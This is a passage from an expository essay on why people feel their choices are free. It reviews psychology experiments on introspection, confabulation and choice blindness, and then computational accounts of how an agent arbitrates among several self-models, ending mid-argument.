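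A defender of Nichols could answer that the possibility never occurred to the spectators. The survey respondents knew about the drawing of the eye because Kozuch and Nichols had described it, but nothing prompted the spectators to think about how long each card had been visible. This is plausible, but it weakens the premise further. The premise would then require only that no hidden cause came to mind, not that a person believes she can detect every cause of her choice.

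(The respondents were also mostly students in one Western country, many of whom had probably heard of Freud. Kozuch and Nichols mention an unpublished pilot study among the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, who thought it impossible for a woman to be deciding to fetch water without knowing that she was. That concerns knowing that one is deciding, though, and the argument depends on knowing why.)

### Easy choices feel freer than torn ones

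Lau and Hiemisch (2017), in *Functional Freedom*, contrast two decisions. Almost anyone choosing between a tasty apple and a rotten one will take the tasty one, and could say exactly why. In the other decision, a person has to choose between giving the main speech at a conference and going sailing with a long-missed friend who is free only that weekend. She has strong reasons on both sides, and her choice is hard to predict. If people felt free because they couldn't see what settles a choice, she should feel freer about the weekend than about the apple.

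*The experience of freedom in decisions* (Lau, Hiemisch and Baumeister, 2015) reports six experiments on whether people feel free because of how they decide, for example by weighing many options or struggling with conflicting reasons, or because they expect or get a good result. The findings supported the second explanation much more strongly. Uncertainty, conflict, effort and the number of options generally made no difference to felt freedom or reduced it, while ease increased it. *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action* (Baumeister, Lau and colleagues, 2018) concludes from these results that people felt freest when they got a good outcome with minimal effort.

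One comparison is especially hard to reconcile with the missing-model account. People felt freer choosing between two equally good options than between two equally bad ones. Yet the gap in their explanations should be about as large in both cases, because the options' merits can't explain why they chose one over the other.

The results on torn choices are more mixed than this suggests, because people's judgments about a choice don't always match their feelings about it. *Do we feel free when we make hard decisions?* (Research Outreach, 2021) describes a later study in which Lau and his colleagues asked people to choose which of three children's homes should receive a donation, and varied how much the information about the homes conflicted. People felt freest when there was no conflict, but they judged the high-conflict choice to be less predetermined, less predictable, and more something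 they had to work out for themselves. Lau's team found the same pattern in samples from the United States and Germany.

So people do regard a torn choice as more open, as we would expect from the missing-model account, but they don't report feeling freer. The simplest explanation is that they take "How free did you feel?" and "Was this settled beforehand?" to be different questions. In interviews, Lau's participants associated feeling free with getting what they wanted and having little uncertainty. In that everyday sense, someone who takes the good apple is entirely free. She knows what settled her choice, but it was her own preference, and nothing stopped her from acting on it. Similarly, Hume's honest friend can feel free in leaving Hume alone.

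Losing an option, like getting a bad outcome, can make people feel less free. In a 2014 study, also described by Research Outreach, Lau's team offered people a choice between the study they had signed up for and a much longer one that paid more. For some people, the team removed the original study, leaving a choice between the longer one and giving up. These people felt less free. The attractiveness of the tasks had a separate effect, so losing an option seems to matter by itself. This fits the view that the feeling of freedom depends partly on a list of available actions, even if making the list longer doesn't increase the feeling.

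These findings also suggest that the spectators in the shopping mall might have felt free because picking a card is easy, nothing depended on it, and they were enjoying themselves, whatever they knew about the causes of their choice. Their average rating was 0.13, close to completely free. Shalom and colleagues used a similar hidden influence in the laboratory, where people watched films of card decks with their heads on a chin rest, and the average rating was 0.46. The two settings differed in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but hiding the cause was clearly not enough to make people in the laboratory feel as free as people at a magic show. Similarly, Pailhès and Kuhn found that how deliberate a choice felt was almost unrelated to how free it felt (a correlation of 0.14).

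### Which version of the account survives

These results contradict the simplest version of the missing-model account, in which a choice feels freer the less a person knows about its causes. That version can't explain why easy choices feel freer than ones people are torn over, or why people who knew they had picked the only card they could see still felt free.

A more modest version, that ignorance may protect the feeling of freedom without producing it, does better. On this view, people feel free for other reasons, such as having options and easily getting what they want, and they continue to feel free as long as they don't notice something interfering. This fits the threshold at 200 milliseconds and Olson's spectators, who could know about the card's visibility without knowing about the magician's plan. It also explains why nobody stops feeling free on learning that they took an apple because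 they like apples.

The account also still helps explain why people feel that nothing settled their choice beforehand. The donation study supports this, since people judged a choice to be more open when their reasons conflicted and so did less to settle it. The evidence is indirect because Lau's team varied how much the reasons conflicted, not how much people knew about causes.

An experiment by Deery and colleagues, reported by Honma and Inarimori, might seem to count against even this. People pressed one of two buttons, one of which would earn them five cents. Some rated whether it felt as if they could choose either button, and others whether it felt as if they didn't know which was the bonus button. They then learned what determinism is. The first group tended to agree that under determinism they couldn't have chosen differently (5.34 out of 7), whereas the second tended to deny that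 under determinism they would have known the bonus button (2.66). Deery and colleagues took this to show that the feeling of being able to choose either option is not a feeling of uncertainty. But people were uncertain about which button paid, not about what would make them press it. In any case, ignorance *causes* a choice to seem open, according to the missing-model account, and a person can be ignorant of something without feeling that she is.

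None of these experimenters told people the hidden cause and then asked them again how free they had felt. The row of four cards would suit such a test. Suppose someone has just pushed the third card, and the experimenter tells her that most people do because it is the easiest to reach. On the modest version, she should become less sure that nothing settled her choice, but she may feel almost as free as before, since she could have reached the other cards and nobody got in her way. If she also learns that the experimenter put the cards there to make her take that one, she should feel less free as well, although the card's being easy to reach caused her choice in both cases.

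## Do people understand their own choices the way they understand other people's?

In Pailhès and Kuhn's cafeteria experiment, people seemed to overlook how a card's position affected other people's choices as well as their own. We would expect this if people apply a single theory of how minds work to everyone, including themselves. A man explaining why he ordered the soup would then be doing much the same thing as a friend explaining it for him.

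The missing-model account seems to require that people understand their own choices differently from other people's. If they were equally unaware of what causes everyone's choices, they should think everyone is equally free. Psychologists have mostly studied how people explain their choices separately from how free people think they are.

### Mind-reading turned inward

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued in 1993 that children build up a theory of the mind and use it to understand both themselves and others. Her evidence included a mistake that many three-year-olds make. A child opens a sweet box and finds pencils inside. Asked what another child will think is in the closed box, she answers "pencils". Asked what she herself thought before she opened it, she again answers "pencils", although she had expected sweets a minute earlier. Children start to get both questions right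 at about the same age. If the child could observe her own beliefs directly, the question about herself should have been much easier.

The second question is about a past belief, though, so she might know her present beliefs directly but remember old ones poorly. Gopnik also had to explain why adults feel that they know their own minds without using a theory. She compared them to expert chess players, who seem to see at a glance that a king is in danger because long practice has made the inference too quick to notice.

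In *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will*, Rimkevičius (2019) defends a related view held by the philosopher Peter Carruthers. According to Carruthers, people use one mental faculty to work out what anyone thinks, themselves included, and it evolved for use on others. It has no direct access to decisions or judgements, so it has to interpret what the person senses, including mental images, inner speech and gut feelings as well as sights and sounds. A woman who hears "soup, I think" in her head interprets this as having decided on soup, much as her friend would if she said it aloud.

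So she has more evidence than her friend, but she uses it in the same way. Carruthers considers it unresolved whether the extra evidence makes her more reliable. His theory predicts that misleading evidence will lead people to attribute the wrong attitudes to themselves, and Rimkevičius considers the pattern of these mistakes the best way to tell the theory from its rivals. Many philosophers reject the theory and hold that people also know their own attitudes in a way they can never know anyone else's.

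### Shoppers, readers and observers

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known evidence that people explain their own choices as an outsider would. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

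People also named causes that had made no difference. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving people found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had added to the impact. The students who hadn't read it predicted it would have moved them too.

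Some people even reversed cause and effect. Students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who had a European accent. He behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Those who saw the cold version disliked him and found his accent irritating, although it was the same in both. They said the accent had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they heard it.

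Adults can also make something like the three-year-old's mistake. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write an essay against their own opinion. The participants believed they had freely agreed to write it, and their opinions moved towards the essay's position. When Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week before, the participants gave their new opinion.

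Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's self-explanations with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. Nisbett and Bellows varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each judgement. Observers who had not read the application answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. In the table, 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

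| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were right about intelligence and wrong about everything else, and the observers were about as accurate each time. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people. Those beliefs are accurate about intelligence, because everyone learns that excellent grades are a sign of it. They are less accurate about liking. For example, people tend to rate someone more favourably if they expect to meet her, which few would guess. When a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has asked himself why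 people enjoy parties, and then quickly checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

They therefore proposed a stricter test of whether someone is aware of what influenced her. Her report must be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. The reports about intelligence were accurate but failed this test, so they are not evidence of grounding. Researchers now use a similar test on AI systems.

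Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person usually knows better than any observer what she is feeling, what she plans to do and what she is paying attention to. But they thought she has no access to the process that leads from one such state to the next. An acquaintance of theirs insisted that he knew how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson point out that this doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

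### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a conjuring trick to give people false evidence about their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason, but in three of the fifteen pairs he secretly handed over the other one. People noticed at the time in only about 13 per cent of these cases. Including those who later said they had suspected something raises the figure to about a quarter. In the rest, people kept the wrong photograph, and many explained why they had preferred it. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

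Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. The man's explanation was certainly a confabulation, because the earrings can't have caused his choice. It is less clear what this shows about ordinary explanations. People's explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident for the switched photographs as for the others, which suggests that they may produce both kinds of explanation in the same way. But a true explanation can sound just like a false one even if people produce them differently. The man may also have known what he liked about the first face while he was choosing, and forgotten it a few seconds later when he was looking at a different face.

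The trick can affect later choices too. In a 2014 study by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people who chose again between the same faces tended to favour the ones they had been misled into thinking they had chosen. They seem to have learned about their own taste by observing what they had apparently chosen, as they might learn about a friend's.

A patient of Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux did something similar in the 1970s. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. The left half, which controlled his speech, saw a picture of a chicken's claw, while the right half saw a snowy scene. When he picked out matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The shovel presumably went with the snow, but the left half had no access to the snowy scene. He said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.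 The left half had to infer the reason for the choice, as an outside observer would, yet the patient showed no sign of thinking he was guessing. The case shows that an explanation can feel like direct knowledge when it isn't, though it doesn't show how often people guess when both halves of the brain are connected.

### What an observer's agreement can prove

Nisbett and Wilson admitted some weaknesses in their studies. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish. A hidden influence that did work may also have been only one of several causes, so people who named another cause could have been right about what mattered most. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that the participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters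 expected.

They also object to the use of observers. Suppose a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and walks away. The man knows why he dislikes the stranger, and anyone who hears the story will give the same explanation. Their agreement doesn't show that he had to work it out as they did.

Another problem with the applicant study is that it compared averages, which can hide knowledge that a person has and an observer lacks. Each woman read only one version of the application, so Nisbett and Bellows could not measure how much the spilled coffee had influenced any particular reader. Suppose the spill makes Ana like the applicant one point more, because she finds it endearing, and makes Ben like her one point less. If both report this correctly, the average effect and the average reported effect are both zero. An observer who guesses that spilled coffee makes no difference will match the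 average but be wrong about both people.

Averaging can't explain why the readers did so badly on three of the four judgements, because if everyone had reported correctly, the averages would have been correct too. But with five details, each figure in the table is based on only five pairs of averages, and one badly measured effect could change it considerably. A later reanalysis of the same study found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their mental processes.

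*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the shoppers in another way. It argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that introspection should only be expected to reveal the process. A shopper might correctly report that she felt each pair of stockings in turn and that the last one seemed smoothest, without knowing that it seemed smoothest because it came last. This is a fair defence of introspection, but the interviewer's question, "Why did you choose that pair?", is at least partly about causes, and her answer leaves one out.

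### When people know better than an observer

Experimenters need many choices from the same person to find out what that person knows about her choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each person make 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table listed nine features of each home, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each feature, and Morris and colleagues compared these ratings with the weights that best explained their choices.

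The two sets of weights agreed closely. The correlation for the average participant was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study of films, where people had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations in the home studies fell only to 0.75 and 0.82. People also reported whether they had used certain short cuts, such as noting which home was better on a feature but not by how much. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

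Morris and colleagues then recruited observers. Each observer saw all of one earlier participant's choices and was paid more for a more accurate description of how that person had chosen. The choosers had received no such bonus, but their reports were still more accurate. The average correlation was 0.80 for choosers and about 0.63 for observers in the study of homes, and 0.57 and about 0.32 in the study of films. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people's reports would generally be no more accurate than observers', and for choices of this kind they were wrong. Morris and colleagues also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for choosers. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

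The choosers may have had an advantage that didn't come from introspection. Someone who knows from past experience that she hates small flats could infer that she had given size a lot of weight. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of renting were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in background. But they accept that their data can't rule it out.

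Carruthers can accept the result too. A woman who thinks "the bigger one again" every few choices has heard herself think it, and her observer hasn't. On his theory she still has to interpret this inner speech, but she has much better evidence to interpret. What the result does contradict is the stronger claim that people have nothing useful to go on except their behaviour and common beliefs about human nature. (It doesn't show that everyone has such evidence or uses it well, as individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who rated themselves as good at introspection were not reliably more accurate.)

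### Which causes people can report

Nisbett and Wilson's own theory predicts much of the difference between Morris's participants and the shoppers. They expected people to report a cause correctly when it is easy to notice or remember, when it is plausible, and when few other plausible causes could be mistaken for it. A home's size is a reason to choose it, and Morris's participants saw it in a table each time, were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, and later found it on a list of features to rate. The shoppers had only one choice from which to spot the influence of position, which is no reason to choose a pair of stockings, and most of them rejected the idea even when the interviewer suggested it. The messy crib fails the third condition, because a vivid description is a plausible cause of being moved even when it has no effect.

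Those conditions don't explain why choosers did better than observers, since a cause that is plausible to one is usually plausible to the other. To do better than an observer, the chooser needs private evidence, such as a memory of which feature she kept looking at or of a rule she consciously adopted. People should therefore explain their choices best when they chose for reasons they were attending to, and worst when they were influenced by something they wouldn't count as a reason. This matches what respondents in Kozuch and Nichols's survey expected to be aware of.

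But reasons don't guarantee accuracy. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), a study of school choice, compared the importance parents said they gave to seven features of schools with the weights their choices implied. The average correlation was only 0.39. This figure isn't directly comparable with Morris's, because it was calculated across parents for each feature, whereas Morris's was calculated across features for each person. The mismatch also made less practical difference than the correlation suggests, since about 16 per cent of 2,828 choices would have changed if parents had followed the weights they said they used.

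A self-model can represent some influences on a choice accurately and omit others. The delivery robot's self-model included the exact weights it gave to speed and safety, so the robot would have done very well in Morris's experiment if the routes had differed only in those two respects. But it couldn't explain why it took route A, because its self-model left out its habit of repeating the last route. The missing-model account is therefore consistent with people knowing their own reasons well, provided that something else often settles close choices.

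### Do people think they are freer than others?

If people see what causes other people's choices more easily than what causes their own, they should think themselves freer. Pronin and Kugler's *People believe they have more free will than others* (2010) reported four experiments that seemed to show this. Inside Science's *Everyone Thinks Everyone Else Has Less Free Will* (2010) gives the details. In the first, 50 students rated their own decisions, such as a choice of career, about one point less predictable on a seven-point scale than a roommate's. In the next two, 28 restaurant workers and 50 students saw more possible paths, both good and bad, in their own futures than in their peers'. In the last, 58 students thought their own behaviour on a Saturday night or after college would depend most on their intentions and desires, and a roommate's most on personality.

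Pronin and Kugler's explanation, which Bownds (2011) quotes in a blog post, is that people give great weight to their own introspections but not to other people's. That may be true, but it isn't quite the missing-model account, because the students in the last experiment did name causes for their own behaviour, namely their intentions and desires. A defender of the account could reply that the students may not know what causes those intentions and desires. A student may intend to go to a party, for example, without knowing why she intends it.

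The result about possible paths has a simpler explanation. A waiter knows he has thought of retraining as a nurse or moving to Spain, but he probably doesn't know what the waiter beside him has thought of. His self-model contains more options because he has better information about himself.

*Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others* (Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment three times, with 1,031 people in total. The largest study also tested what happens when the same person rates both lives. The table gives the average predictability ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the difference between them divided by how much people's ratings typically varied.

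| Participants | Whose life each person rated | Own | Other's | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 students in Hong Kong | One or the other | 3.63 | 4.34 | 0.84 |
| 126 US students online | One or the other | 4.25 | 4.57 | 0.30 |
| 424 US students online | One or the other | 3.27 | 3.58 | 0.33 |
| 434 US students online | Both | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0.00 |

The difference in the original experiment was 1.08. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person rating someone else's life would give a higher rating than a random person rating their own about 78 per cent of the time. With a difference of 0.33, that falls to about 59 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected with no effect.

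The remaining effect was mostly about future decisions. People did not reliably rate their own past decisions as less predictable than another person's in any of the three studies, although the averages leaned that way. This is hard to explain with the missing-model account, because people can lack explanations for past choices too, like a man who doesn't know why he proposed in March. It is easier to explain if, as Yudkowsky thinks, a choice seems open because the person hasn't made it yet.

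When people rated both lives, the difference disappeared. Chandrashekar and colleagues reasoned that if people called themselves unpredictable out of vanity, they would still do so when they compared themselves with someone else. They think it more likely that people who consider only one life overlook something, and correct for this when they consider both. For example, a person thinking only about her own career may remember the alternatives she considered, then realise that her friend must have considered some too when she turns to her friend's career. Or she may just want her answers to look consistent. In either case, the experiment gives little reason to think that people firmly believe they are less predictable than others.

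It is also doubtful whether the ratings measured freedom. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that the usual questionnaires about belief in free will don't directly mention unpredictability, and that nobody asked the participants whether they connected the two. Some people do seem to connect them, since an earlier study cited in the paper found that people attribute more free will to exceptional than to routine behaviour. But predictable behaviour needn't seem unfree, as the case of Hume's honest friend shows.

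### Changing one's mind

People make the opposite judgement about beliefs. Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) found in seven studies that people think others are more able to change their beliefs at will than they are themselves. A woman may feel that she couldn't stop believing in climate change if she tried, but think that her uncle could start believing in it if he chose to. According to PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (2020), participants judging other people tended to rely on general ideas such as "Anyone can choose to believe anything." Cusimano thinks people's sense of having little control over their own beliefs is probably closer to the truth.

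A general wish to feel in control doesn't easily explain this finding, because it should make people exaggerate their control over their beliefs as well as their actions. When the woman considers her own belief, she thinks of the evidence for it, which seems to leave her no choice. When she considers her uncle's, she may not know what evidence he has. The missing-model account can explain why she feels less free about her own belief, since she can see what settles it. But on that account, people will feel freer than others only where they see less of what constrains them than of what constrains others, and this finding shows that they don't always see less.

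Observers can see such constraints in other people when they have the relevant facts. *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning* (Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people judge others' freedom by using a simple theory of how reasoning works. According to this theory, a person can decide whether to start reasoning about something, but not what she will conclude. If she considers strong evidence that her business is failing, she will come to believe that it is. She can avoid this only by not thinking about the evidence or by forgetting it.

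Six experiments supported the proposal for beliefs, desires and intentions. In additional studies, the better a character's reasons supported a change of mind, the easier participants thought it would be for her to reason her way to it (a correlation of 0.83). The correlation reversed to −0.65 when the character could take a pill that made her forget what she had just learned. Participants were judging what her reasons allowed from her own point of view, not just whether they approved of the result.

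The theory also explains a puzzling result that Cusimano and colleagues take from earlier research. When a ship's captain throws his cargo overboard in a storm to keep the ship from sinking, people tend to say he couldn't have done otherwise. If he throws a passenger overboard instead, they tend to say he could have. He was physically able to do otherwise in both cases, but good reasoning would lead him to throw the cargo overboard, not the passenger.

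In Lau's studies, by contrast, people felt freest when the choice was easy, like choosing a tasty apple over a rotten one. The captain's choice is also easy in this sense, since he has one good option and knows it. But unlike the person with the apple, he loses something either way, and Lau found that bad options reduce felt freedom even when they are equally bad. Observers who say the captain had no choice may therefore be describing something close to what he would feel, though none of these experiments collected answers from both the chooser and an observer about the same decision.

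## What happens when an agent has several models and must choose among them?

An agent with several models of itself needs some way of settling which one to use, and it may know nothing about how this happens. For example, a man limps into a clinic and says he has torn a ligament. When the doctor asks why he didn't come sooner, he says he was afraid of needing an operation. He has explained the limp by the state of his knee and the delay by his state of mind, probably without noticing that he switched kinds of explanation. An agent could therefore explain a choice correctly and still be unable to say why it chose in that way rather than another.

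### Why one self-model is not enough

In 1965 Minsky argued that the physical and psychological parts of a self-model stay separate because each is useful without the other. When we see a vase on a high shelf, we can ask what holds it up or who put it there, and the answer to one question rarely helps with the other. He thought even a scientific theory covering both parts would hardly change everyday thinking. Chemistry is still a separate subject, although quantum theory underlies it, because quantum theory is too remote from most of its practical problems. Similarly, a complete theory of the brain would be little help to a woman wondering why her brother is in a bad mood.

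Forty years later, Minsky (2005) argued in *The Self* that people have many more than two models of themselves. He began with how people model their friends. Charles finds Joan selfish and rather conceited on social occasions, but at work she is helpful and undervalues herself. If he adjusts his model to fit how she acts at work, it fails on social occasions, so he ends up with two models. Joan has the same difficulty modeling herself, and a single model that covered her whole life would be too complicated to use.

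These models need not agree. *Self-Models and Self-Consciousness*, a section of Minsky's *The Emotion Machine*, gives an example that he credits to the philosopher Drew McDermott. Joan has a model called "Myself" with two parts, Body and Mind. She can use it to answer "Do you have a mind?", but she can answer "Where is your mind?" only if the model also links her mind to her head. With a different model she might give a different answer. So the quality of Joan's thinking depends both on how good her models are and on how well she chooses one for each situation.

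Minsky also thought that people have several "sub-personalities", each with somewhat different goals. Joan's Business Self might prefer the profitable option, her Ethical Self the one that fits her ideals, and her Social Self the one that would please her friends. Her decision depends partly on which one is active.

This claim is bolder than the one about models and doesn't follow from it. A driver can own a street map and a map of petrol stations without the two competing to steer the car. Minsky supports the bolder claim mainly with familiar experiences, such as how a friend who falls in love seems to become someone else. But other researchers have worked out in detail how competing models could share control of behaviour.

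### Weighting each model by its errors

Suppose a woman picks up a milk carton without knowing whether it is full. She needs to pull hard if it is full and gently if it is empty. *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control* (Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato, 2001) describes a system that handles such cases with several pairs of models. In each pair, one model predicts what a movement will do, and the other computes the command to send to the muscles. The better a pair's predictions, the more influence it has on the movement.

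If *e* is the error in a model's prediction, its weight (which Haruno and colleagues call its responsibility) is:

> weight of model *i* = exp(−*e*ᵢ²/2σ²) ÷ the sum of exp(−*e*ⱼ²/2σ²) over all the models *j*

Here σ is the typical size of the errors that noise would cause even in a correct model. The division makes the weights add up to 1. With σ = 1 and two models whose squared errors are 1 and 4, the numerators are 0.61 and 0.14, and the weights are 0.82 and 0.18. If the first pair's command is a pull of 4 units and the second pair's is a pull of 10, the arm pulls with about 5.1 units.

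The weights depend strongly on σ. With σ = 2, the same errors give weights of 0.59 and 0.41, so the two models share control almost equally. With σ = 0.5, the better model has over 99 per cent of the weight.

The formula can't be used to choose a pair before the woman touches the carton, because there are no errors yet. Haruno and colleagues therefore give each pair a prior probability based on what the object looks like, and multiply the top line of the formula by it before dividing. Suppose the carton looks full but is empty.

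| | Weight of the "full" model | Weight of the "empty" model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lift | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| If the squared errors are 4 (full) and 1 (empty) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| If the squared errors are 9 (full) and 0 (empty) | 0.09 | 0.91 |

A moderate surprise leaves the wrong model mostly in control, but a large one quickly overrides the cue from the carton's appearance. Haruno and colleagues simulated an arm that had learned to associate shapes with weights. When they gave it an object with a familiar shape but the wrong weight, it also began with the wrong models and corrected itself during the movement.

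The weights also control how much each model learns. The models start out alike, but whichever one predicts a situation best learns most from it, so they gradually specialise. Minsky had similarly suggested that the two parts of a person's self-model develop from something vaguer and become more distinct over time.

The weights in this system follow from the models' errors, so nothing examines the models and picks one, and the system needs no model of how it distributes control. If people lift cartons in this way, a woman could truthfully report that the carton was lighter than she expected without knowing anything about the weights on her models. The simulations show that the method works, but not that the brain uses it.

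### When habit takes over from planning

Habit and planning reach decisions by different methods. Planning works forward from each possible action to its results. Habit stores a single number for each action, an estimate of the reward it will eventually bring, with no record of what the reward is. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains how a brain could decide which to rely on.

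Experiments on rats can distinguish the two. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then go to a tray for a food pellet. The experimenters make the pellets unattractive by feeding the rats plenty of them or by pairing them with illness. They then test whether the rats still press the lever, but deliver no pellets, so the rats can't learn anything new about the reward. After moderate training, the rats press much less, which suggests that they are planning, but after long training they keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

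Daw and colleagues propose that the brain values each action using whichever method, planning or habit, gives the less uncertain estimate, even if the other method's estimate is higher. Early in training, planning gives less uncertain estimates because it makes better use of limited experience. Once a rat finds food in the tray, planning can immediately use this to value the lever, whereas the stored values that habit relies on change one step at a time. But each step of planning introduces errors, and these remain however long the training lasts. Recalling a stored value introduces hardly any error, so with enough practice habit's estimates become less uncertain than planning's.

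The rule also explains why going to the tray seems to remain sensitive to the food's value after long training. The tray is only one step from the food, so planning has fewer chances to go wrong. The evidence for this sensitivity is weaker, because in the main experiment the effect was reliable only when the researchers combined several groups of rats. Rats also keep planning after long training when they can earn two foods with two different actions. Daw and colleagues suggest that the rats' experience is then spread over more actions, which leaves the stored values uncertain.

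Later research on people gives the rule mixed support. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, started from earlier evidence that the relative reliability of the two methods affects how much each controls behaviour, and added that task complexity matters too. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested whether people can learn which method suits their environment, and concluded that the environment's demands do guide the choice.

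However, people may not always use both methods. Many of these studies use a task in which a first choice leads to a second stage, where the rewards change over time. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) found that people who received fuller instructions relied almost entirely on planning, and showed that choices in this task can look like a mixture of habit and planning when they aren't. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 59 people and did not find pure planning, so the question remains open.

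Researchers also disagree about what makes a method reliable. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025), a study of monkeys, compared four measures of reliability for a related pair of learning systems, including the size of recent errors in predicting rewards and the difference in value between the two options. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a 2019 review, concluded that nobody yet knew whether the brain has an arbitrator that regulates the two methods. The evidence that rats can act either from habit or from a plan is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rule for choosing between them.

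### A robot that tested rival models of its body

An agent can also act to find out which of its models is best. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that had to work out how its own parts fitted together. It kept several models of its body and used each to predict what its sensors would register after various movements. It then made the movement for which the predictions differed most, and improved the models by comparing their predictions with the result.

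Suppose three candidate models predict that bending one leg will tilt the body by 10, 11 and 12 degrees, and that bending another will tilt it by 2, 15 and 30 degrees. The second movement is the better test, because almost any result will count against at least two of the models.

Once the robot had a good model, it used the model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its models without being told what was missing and found a different way of walking.

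Later robots have learned more detailed models of their bodies. The robot arm in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2022) learned from camera images to predict which points in space its body would occupy in any position. Its predictions were accurate to about 1 per cent of its workspace, and it could use them to plan movements and detect damage.

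These robots have self-models, but the models represent their bodies, not their choices. The four-legged robot could use its models to predict that bending a leg would tilt it by 15 degrees. It had no model of the rule that made it pick the movement for which its models' predictions differed most, because that rule was part of the program the researchers had written.

### Choosing how to choose

People can sometimes think about which method to use. According to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, this is what gives them free will. Johnson-Laird, in *A taxonomy of thinking* (1988), describes someone who is deciding whether to put milk or lemon in their tea. They can do this at several levels:

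| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Pours in the milk without thinking about it |
| 1 | Considers which they would prefer, then adds milk or lemon |
| 2 | Considers whether to go by preference, ask their spouse or spin a coin, then uses one of these methods |

Most choices involve only the first two levels, because a method usually comes to mind without thought. To reach level 2, a person needs a model of their own abilities that includes several ways of deciding. Johnson-Laird admits that this model is incomplete and may be partly wrong, but he sees no limit in principle to how many levels a person could add.

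He thinks the same ability distinguishes people from programs that pursue goals. A program may represent a future state and work out how to bring it about, but it acts only as if it had intentions. People also know they can do this, and they use that knowledge. A smoker who knows she tends to break her resolutions might give her cigarettes away as well as resolving to stop.

This is close to the opposite of the missing-model account. Johnson-Laird agrees that people don't know the roots of many of their decisions, but he says their freedom comes from what their self-models allow them to do. Both views could be true, since Johnson-Laird is explaining why people are free and Minsky was explaining why they think they are.

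Johnson-Laird also gives special importance to arbitrary methods of choosing, such as spinning a coin. They free a person from calculating self-interest and from the habits that suit an animal to its environment. It isn't obvious that they give her more control, because the coin determines the result. She controls the decision to use the coin, but she would have just as much control over a decision to ask her husband instead.

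People are also rather bad at choosing arbitrarily without a coin. Hills (2019), in *Neurocognitive free will*, reviews experiments in which people try to produce random sequences of numbers. Their sequences become more predictable when they do another demanding task at the same time. Hills concludes that conscious effort helps regulate how unpredictable a person is. Effort may help only by keeping people from repeating familiar patterns, but even that would mean they can adopt unpredictability as a method when they want to.

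### What chooses the way of choosing?

If choosing how to choose makes a choice free, it seems that something must also choose how to choose how to choose. The objection runs as follows:

1. A choice is free only if the person freely chose the method that produced it.
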